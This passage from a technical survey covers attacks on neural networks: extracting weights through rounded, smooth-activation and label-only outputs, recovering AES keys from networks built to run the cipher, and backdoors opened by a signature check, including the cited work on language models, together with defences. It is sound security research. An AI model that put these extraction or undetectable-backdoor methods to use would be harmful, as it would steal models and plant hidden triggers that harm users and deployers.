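The attack fails under coarse rounding because the steps become too large to fit between switching points. With a slope of 1, moving the output by 64 units takes a step of about 0.0005 at the third setting, but 0.5 if the outputs are multiples of 1/128. Noman and colleagues conclude that rounding to about 8 bits, or multiples of 1/128, is safe. Their results cast doubt on this, because at that setting they extracted one network with two hidden layers with an average output error of only 11%. All these networks were tiny, and an extraction counted as a success if the average error was less than half the average output.

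Smooth activation functions such as GELU have no switching points, but their curvature reveals weights. *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks* (Hasan and Vassilev, 2026) attacks a block with 128 hidden neurons inside a small image transformer. The attack measures how the outputs curve in many directions and looks for a set of weight directions that would explain all the measurements. It took 8,193 queries.

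The attack's score was the average cosine between the true and recovered directions, where 1 means a perfect match. On the GELU networks, the attack scored 0.92. Rounding the outputs of one such network to four decimals cut the score to 0.33, but making the measurement step 30 times as long restored it to 0.92. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 also cut the score to 0.33, and the longer step raised it back to 0.91.

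The formula for curvature explains why the longer step helps. The attacker estimates it as

(f(x + h) − 2f(x) + f(x − h)) / h²,

where h is the step. Rounding to four decimals changes each output by at most 0.00005, so it can change the whole numerator by 0.0002. Dividing by h² turns this into an error of 2 for a step of 0.01, but only 0.002 for a step of 0.3. Longer steps also blur the curvature, so the attacker has to look for a compromise. Hasan and Vassilev chose the step that gave the most consistent measurements, which required no knowledge of the weights.

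This attack needs direct access to the inputs and outputs of an inner block, which an ordinary chatbot service doesn't offer. It also recovers approximate directions rather than exact weights. Hasan and Vassilev used 12,000 further queries to fit the block's remaining numbers and put the copied block into the original network, which then gave the same answer as before on more than 92% of pictures.

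### When the service returns only labels

Returning only a label is the coarsest way to round a network's output. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) notes that earlier researchers on extraction regarded this as a defence. But an attacker can get precise information from labels by choosing the inputs precisely. If one picture is labelled "cat" and another "fox", the attacker can mix the two, check the label, and keep halving the interval in which it changes. After fifty labels, the attacker has located the change to within 10^−15 of the distance between the pictures.

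The boundary between two labels is flat as long as no neuron switches, and it bends where one does. Its angles therefore reveal weights, as the slopes did above. The attack requires a service that accepts very finely graded inputs and calculates with them precisely. Pictures with 256 brightness levels per pixel restrict the attacker to much coarser inputs.

Researchers disagree about how practical these attacks are. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presents a method whose running time should grow only moderately with network size. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) disputes this and treats numerical errors as an unsolved problem. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) proposes a complete label-only attack.

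### A defence that only confused the software

A failed attack may be due to a flaw in the attacker's program rather than a strong defence. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, trained networks so that different neurons had similar weights. They expected such neurons to switch at almost the same point, which would mix up their effects on the slope. Existing attacks failed to extract these networks within 48 hours.

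*Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the attack measured individual neurons correctly but then sorted the measurements wrongly. When the researchers measured slopes around the switching points in six protected networks, small steps never crossed two first-layer switching points at once. The attack's software assigned two measurements to the same neuron if about 10 of the 784 weights had matching ratios, a condition that different neurons with similar weights easily meet.

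Wu and colleagues changed this rule to compare all the weights and the constant term. The share of first-layer neurons recovered rose from 0% to 100% in all six networks, with errors of at most about 2 parts in 10 million. They did not extract the later layers.

They also didn't test the defence together with output rounding, which would force an attacker to use longer steps. With steps of 0.001, up to 3.4% of their measurements crossed two or more switching points, so the combination might hinder an attacker more than either defence alone.

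### How to run the test

The tester should assume that the attacker knows the whole defence, including the circuit, the rounding step and the distribution of the noise. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a 2019 checklist by Carlini and others, which calls for attacks adapted to the defence, several different kinds of attack, and a check that each attack has run long enough. AutoAttack, a popular package of four attacks, covers part of the checklist, but its settings are fixed, so the tester still has to write an attack for the particular defence.

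That attack should calculate gradients through a smooth substitute for any rounding or inexact step, and average them over the defence's random choices. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) uses both adaptations to attack a system that finds faulty products in pictures. The system's detection score on one dataset was 97.7% without an attack, 76.2% under ordinary PGD, and 67.1% under the adapted attack. On another dataset the adapted attack was slightly weaker than PGD, so a tester should run both and count the defence as failing on a picture if either attack succeeds.

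With a random defence, the attacker may also be able to submit the same picture repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 64%.

Next, the tester varies the amount of noise in the defence and the size of the changes the attacker may make. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that an attack can do well at one size and poorly at another, and recommends plotting accuracy over the whole range. For extraction, the tester should also vary the length of the measurement steps. Some results suggest that the attack is at fault:

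| Result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack | The gradients are misleading, or the many-step attack has poor settings |
| An attack without gradients beats one that uses them | The defence hides its gradients |
| Pictures made on the undefended network work better than a direct attack | The defence hides its gradients |
| The network keeps its accuracy even when the attacker may change the picture completely | The attack doesn't work |
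| Averaging over more runs keeps raising the success rate | The attacker has used too few runs |

In Guesmi and colleagues' test with a substitute network, one-step FGSM succeeded 22% of the time and many-step PGD never did. PGD's 0% is therefore weak evidence of how well the defence would resist a better attack. The result doesn't prove that the defence hides its gradients, because a many-step attack can also fail by adapting too closely to the substitute.

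The results should include the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs and the success rate of the same attacks on the undefended network. They should also include the number of inputs attacked, which may be very small if an attack takes days per picture.

A test of an extraction defence should also count the attacker's queries. On a network with about 3,300 weights, Noman and colleagues' adapted attack used 7.7 million queries under the finest rounding and 12.2 million when outputs were rounded to multiples of 8 × 10^−6. Few ordinary customers send that many, so Noman and colleagues suggest combining rounding with a limit on queries or a check for suspicious ones. The limit has to cover attackers who open several accounts.

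## Running an exact cipher inside a neural network

A developer might want a neural network itself to decrypt its input, check that a prompt comes from an authorised user, or add a watermark to its output. The weights that extraction attacks recover could then include a cryptographic key. Shamir and colleagues suggest that such designs may become useful if chips built only for neural networks become widespread. The cipher would have to run on layers that process real numbers and still compute every bit correctly.

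Researchers have repeatedly tried to teach networks to encrypt with AES by training them on pairs of plaintexts and ciphertexts, and have always failed. A good cipher leaves no simple patterns in the examples, so the network memorises the pairs it has seen and can't encrypt anything else. In *Deep Neural Cryptography*, which appeared at the Eurocrypt conference in 2026, Shamir and colleagues set the weights by hand instead.

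### Building AES from ReLU units

AES needs only two kinds of operation, XOR and table lookup. XOR returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A table lookup replaces 8 bits with 8 others, as in the S-box, the nonlinear table that AES applies to each byte.

XOR takes two ReLU units:

XOR(x, k) = ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x).

Both units return 0 if x and k are equal, and one returns 1 if they differ. When k is a bit of the secret key, it is part of the network's weights, so for k = 1 the first unit is ReLU(x − 1).

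Shamir and colleagues build the tables from units that are each nonzero for only one binary input. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) is 1 for the input 101 and 0 for the other seven three-bit inputs. They call this a corner function, because the eight inputs are the corners of a cube. Each of the S-box's eight output bits is 1 for exactly 128 of the 256 inputs, so it is the sum of 128 corner functions, and the whole S-box takes 1,024 units.

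With binary inputs, every value in these formulas is a small whole number, which floating-point formats store exactly. There are therefore no rounding errors, and the network returns the correct ciphertext.

### Reading the key with inputs that aren't bits

A neural network that implements AES accepts any numbers as input, whereas an ordinary AES program accepts only bits. An attacker can therefore give the network a "plaintext" with values such as 0.3 and −7 in place of bits, and the output depends on the key in ways that a real ciphertext doesn't.

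To find one key bit, the attacker sets the matching plaintext bit x to 0 and moves it slightly in both directions, leaving all other bits unchanged. The XOR formula gives these results:

| Key bit | Result for x = −0.1 | Result for x = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

If the key bit is 0, the rest of the network receives the same value both times, so the two outputs are identical. If the bit is 1, the values differ, and the later rounds usually carry the difference through to the output. The mixing that makes AES sensitive to single-bit changes therefore helps the attacker, who only has to check whether the outputs match.

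AES-128 starts by combining the plaintext with its 128-bit key, so repeating the test for each bit recovers the whole key. This took 512 pairs of inputs in a sample run that Shamir and colleagues published with their code. The attack succeeded in all their tests on full AES-128, and the code has the conference's badge for reproduced results. With some changes, the same idea also works with the sigmoid, a smooth activation function.

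Kim (2026), in *Assessing Geometric Security of AES Neural Realizations*, reports finding the same weakness in AES-128, AES-192 and AES-256, and recovering every key in tests on 1,000 random keys. It is less clear how far this applies to the longer keys, because AES-256 uses only half of its key in the first step. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, state that the known attacks recover only this first half. Kim's query count grows with the number of rounds, so that attack may assume separate access to each round. Kim and Lee's attack finds the second half of an AES-256 key with about 2^39 queries, which would take roughly three days at the speed Shamir and colleagues measured for their AES-128 network.

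### Why real-valued queries help so much

A corner function returns 1 for one string of n bits and 0 for all others, like a password check. Someone who can submit only bits learns almost nothing from each 0 and needs about 2^n queries to find the password. Even a quantum computer would need about 2^(n/2) queries.

With real-valued inputs, n queries are enough. The attacker sets every input to 0.5 and then adds n to one input at a time. For the password 101 and the corner function above, the results are:

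| Query | Value before ReLU | Answer | Password bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| (0.5, 3.5, 0.5) | −3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 3.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |

For a 128-bit password, the attacker needs 128 queries instead of about 3 × 10^38.

One defence is to clip every input to the range from 0 to 1 by computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). This stops the password search, because a clipped query can get a response from at most two corners. It also stops the attack on XOR, since the attacker can no longer move x below 0.

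But clipping doesn't protect AES. Shamir and colleagues found another attack that uses the S-box, which turns the byte 01010010 into 00000000. If the corner functions are narrow enough, all of them return 0 near that byte, so small changes to the input have no effect. Near any other byte, at least one output bit is 1 and changes slightly with the input. The attacker tries different plaintext bytes until small changes stop affecting the output. If this happens at 11110000, the key byte is

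11110000 XOR 01010010 = 10100010.

AES-128 has 16 key bytes, and recovering each takes at most 256 tries, so the full key takes at most 4,096. The published sample run recovered the full key using 4,096 pairs.

### Blanking the output between 0 and 1

No continuous network can turn every input into exactly 0 or 1, because its output must pass through the values in between. Shamir and colleagues make sure an attacker sees nothing useful while this happens. They compare this to a theatre turning off the lights while stagehands change the furniture.

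Each input first passes through a steep step function,

STEP(x) = 3 × (ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3)),

which returns 0 up to 1/3 and 1 from 2/3 onwards. Only inputs in the middle third can still give something other than a bit.

To hide those cases, the network also calculates a mask. Each input contributes

3 × (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1/3) − ReLU(x − 2/3) + ReLU(x − 1)),

which is 0 for any input up to 0 or from 1 onwards, rises to 1 in the middle third, and falls again. The mask is the sum of these contributions. The network subtracts it from every output bit and replaces negative results with 0. The table shows the effect when one input varies and the others are proper bits.

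| Input | After the step function | Mask | What a ciphertext bit of 1 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output bits also pass through a step function before the subtraction. Without the step function, the AES layers might return 4 for an input of 0.5, and subtracting a mask of 1 would still leave 3.

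The security proof shows that real-valued queries reveal nothing that binary queries don't, because someone without the key could predict every answer from ordinary AES encryptions. If any input lies in the middle third, the answer is all zeros. Otherwise, they round each input to 0 or 1, ask for the AES encryption of those bits, and subtract the mask, which doesn't depend on the key.

The protection adds a constant number of layers, and the number of extra units grows only in proportion to the number of inputs and outputs. In Shamir and colleagues' benchmark, the protection slowed encryption by 2.8% for a single block and 0.3% for a batch of 10,000. The protected network processed 512 blocks, enough for 2,048 tokens, in about 6 milliseconds, while Llama 3.1 8B took 1.79 seconds to process that many tokens.

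### The repair with rounded numbers

The proof assumes exact real numbers, but networks use floating-point numbers. Kim and Lee recovered the full key of the protected AES-128 network with 128 chosen queries, using an input value that the step function fails to turn into a bit. The attack worked in BF16, FP16, and the 32-bit and 64-bit formats.

A calculation in BF16 shows how the step function can fail. Between 32 and 64, BF16 numbers come in steps of 0.25. For an input of 40, 40 − 1/3 rounds to 39.75 and 40 − 2/3 rounds to 39.25. Their difference is 0.5, so the step function returns 1.5 instead of 1. The mask should catch this, but it comes out as

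3 × (40 − 39.75 − 39.25 + 39) = 0,

so the output stays visible. XOR then turns 1.5 into 1.5 if the key bit is 0 and into 0.5 if it is 1, and the S-box receives a number that depends on the key and isn't a bit. Higher precision only moves the problem to larger inputs. In the 64-bit format, steps of 0.25 occur just above 10^15.

Rounding does no harm here when the inputs are bits, but an attacker can choose the one input where it does. Kim and Lee block their attack with a clamp that forces every finite input into the range from 0 to 1 before the step function. The formula 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) does this without subtracting one large number from another. The proof for exact numbers still holds with a clamp, but nobody has yet proved that the whole construction is secure with rounded numbers.

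The proof also assumes that the attacker cannot see or change the weights. Anyone who obtains the model file can read the key from it, so the construction suits a hosted service or a chip that hides its weights, but not a model that people download. The proof does not cover attacks that flip bits in memory, such as the Rowhammer attacks described earlier.

Shamir and colleagues add that the mask would also protect a network's ordinary weights against extraction. This works only if legitimate inputs are bits, because the mask distorts or erases the network's output for any other input.

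### Checking a signature inside a network

A signature check contains no secret for an attacker to extract. The danger is that the network may accept a "signature" made of real numbers that no ordinary program would accept, much as the password check above responded to (3.5, 0.5, 0.5).

The same repair prevents this. If any part of the signature lies in the middle third, the mask forces the answer to 0, meaning "invalid". If the network accepts a real-valued signature, rounding it to bits gives a valid ordinary signature. Finding a real-valued signature that the network accepts is therefore as hard as forging an ordinary one, at least with exact arithmetic.

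### Backdoors that open with a signature

A dishonest developer can also use a signature check to build a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company hides a backdoor in the network, then sells applicants small changes to their applications that guarantee approval, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount.

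The construction divides the input into three parts: the main data w, one bit y, and a section σ as long as a signature. The backdoored network then works as follows:

- if σ is a valid signature on w and y, it returns the answer that y specifies
- otherwise, it returns the original network's answer.

To use the backdoor, the company sets y to the answer it wants, signs w and y with its private key, and writes the signature into σ. With an n-bit signature, this changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

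The theorem states that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist. In these schemes, even someone who has seen many signatures can't produce a new valid one. Such schemes exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an assumption that nearly all cryptography relies on.

The backdoor is black-box undetectable, meaning that someone who can only submit inputs and see answers can't tell the two networks apart in a reasonable time. The networks differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so finding a difference would require forging one. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing other people's doctored applications doesn't help anyone make a new one.

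Someone who inspects the weights may notice the checker, but they can't find an input that triggers it without forging a signature. Further training usually leaves the backdoor in place. The checker always returns 0 on ordinary inputs, so the gradients for its weights vanish and training doesn't change them.

The proof assumes that all inputs are bits. Goldwasser and colleagues say in one sentence that it extends easily to real numbers, for example by using the sign of each number as a bit. Their networks use threshold units, which jump from 0 to 1 and can read a sign exactly. ReLU units can't jump, so they can't read every sign exactly. Shamir and colleagues call the restriction to binary inputs technically correct but say that it "missed all the fun". A bank that can submit real numbers to a checker built from ReLU units might trigger the backdoor without a signature. The mask would prevent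 this, so it helps dishonest developers as much as honest ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors for two simple kinds of network with random first-layer weights. Nobody can detect these backdoors, even with full access to the weights and training data. Their security depends on other assumptions, such as the hardness of certain lattice problems. They are easy to copy, because the company activates them by adding the same secret pattern to every input. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) makes a backdoor that is hard to copy and stays hidden even from someone with the weights. It does this by scrambling a network that contains a signature check, so that reading the weights doesn't reveal the check. It again assumes binary inputs.

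### A checker beside the network

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, implemented the signature backdoor for image classifiers. They hid a message and its signature in the lowest bits of chosen pixels. An ordinary program extracts them, checks the signature, and replaces the network's answer if the signature is valid.

The checker also has legitimate uses. A model's owner can prove that a competitor's service runs a stolen copy by showing that signed test pictures produce prearranged wrong answers. Another version gives correct predictions only to users with a valid signature. A third assigns each user a signature and a matching set of test pictures, so that the owner can trace a leaked copy.

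Because the checker is a separate digital program, it reads exact bits and avoids the attacks on ReLU-based ciphers. Retraining the network doesn't affect it. However, a thief who has the complete software can delete the checker. Ngo and colleagues also point out that their watermark doesn't protect against someone who trains a copy on the model's answers.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

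A user who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to make it useless. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest a form of the randomised smoothing described earlier, which works if the added noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. But a developer who knows the amount of noise can protect the hidden signature with an error-correcting code, and very strong noise would also ruin the network's ordinary answers.

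Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use random inputs that can be far from the suspicious one. Suppose a model should compute 3x modulo 101, but its developer has made it return 0 instead of 21 for x = 7. The user picks a random number, say 40, and queries the model at 7 + 40 = 47 and at 40. The model returns 40 and 19, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7.

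Each of the two queries is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the developer can't prepare for them. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, an attempt fails at most 2% of the time. A majority vote over nine attempts with fresh random numbers is wrong less than one time in a million. Smoothing lacks this protection because its queries all lie near the suspicious input, and the developer can corrupt that whole neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the model's average accuracy.

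The method needs only the model's answers, not its weights, but it relies on a known relationship between the right answers to different questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their results for data whose true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to certain functions of bits, including shallow decision trees. They also prove that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data. Nobody knows of a comparable relationship for photographs or text, so the method doesn't yet protect the networks people most often download.

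### Can a network make a cipher tolerate faults?

A single fault during encryption can reveal an AES key. In *Enhancing Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks for Security-Critical Applications*, Alam, Bag and colleagues (2019) aimed to prevent this by using neural networks' tolerance of errors. They trained a network to replace one small part of AES, the XOR of a data byte with a key byte followed by the S-box. Training works because there are only 256 possible inputs, so the network can memorise the output for each. It learns the table for one fixed key byte, so a new key requires new training.

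The main version has 8 inputs, 128 hidden units and 256 outputs, one for each possible byte. It selects the byte whose output has the highest score, so an error too small to change which score is highest leaves the result exactly right. The hand-built AES network has no such step, and an error of 0.1 in one of its weights can carry into the next round.

Alam and colleagues tested every possible wrong value of a single weight or constant. Of about 264 million combinations of fault and input, 6,978 produced a wrong byte. Penalising large weights during training reduced the failure rate from about one in 38,000 to about one in 8 million.

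These figures assume that all faults are equally likely, so they describe random error. In the first network, almost every weight in the second layer had some faulty value that changed the output for some input. The second network had far fewer sensitive weights, but an attacker needs only one. Alam and colleagues argue that a designer can give those few weights special protection. This would help against an attacker who can change nothing but one stored weight per run. However, the count of sensitive weights leaves out faults in the hidden units' values, in the choice of the highest score, and in the program's sequence of steps.

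Their laser experiment suggests that this matters. They aimed the laser at the sequence of steps in a microcontroller running an earlier network, and 13% of the faults produced a wrong output. That network had a different design and no limits on its weights, so the figure isn't directly comparable, but it is thousands of times higher than the calculated rates. The rest of AES is also still ordinary logic, in which a single fault can do full damage.

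A fault that leaves the output correct may still help an attacker. The weights depend on the key byte, so an attacker who sees which faults change the output may be able to narrow down the key, even if few of them do. Designers can catch wrong outputs more simply by decrypting each ciphertext before release and comparing the result with the original plaintext, but this check would also show an attacker which faults had an effect.
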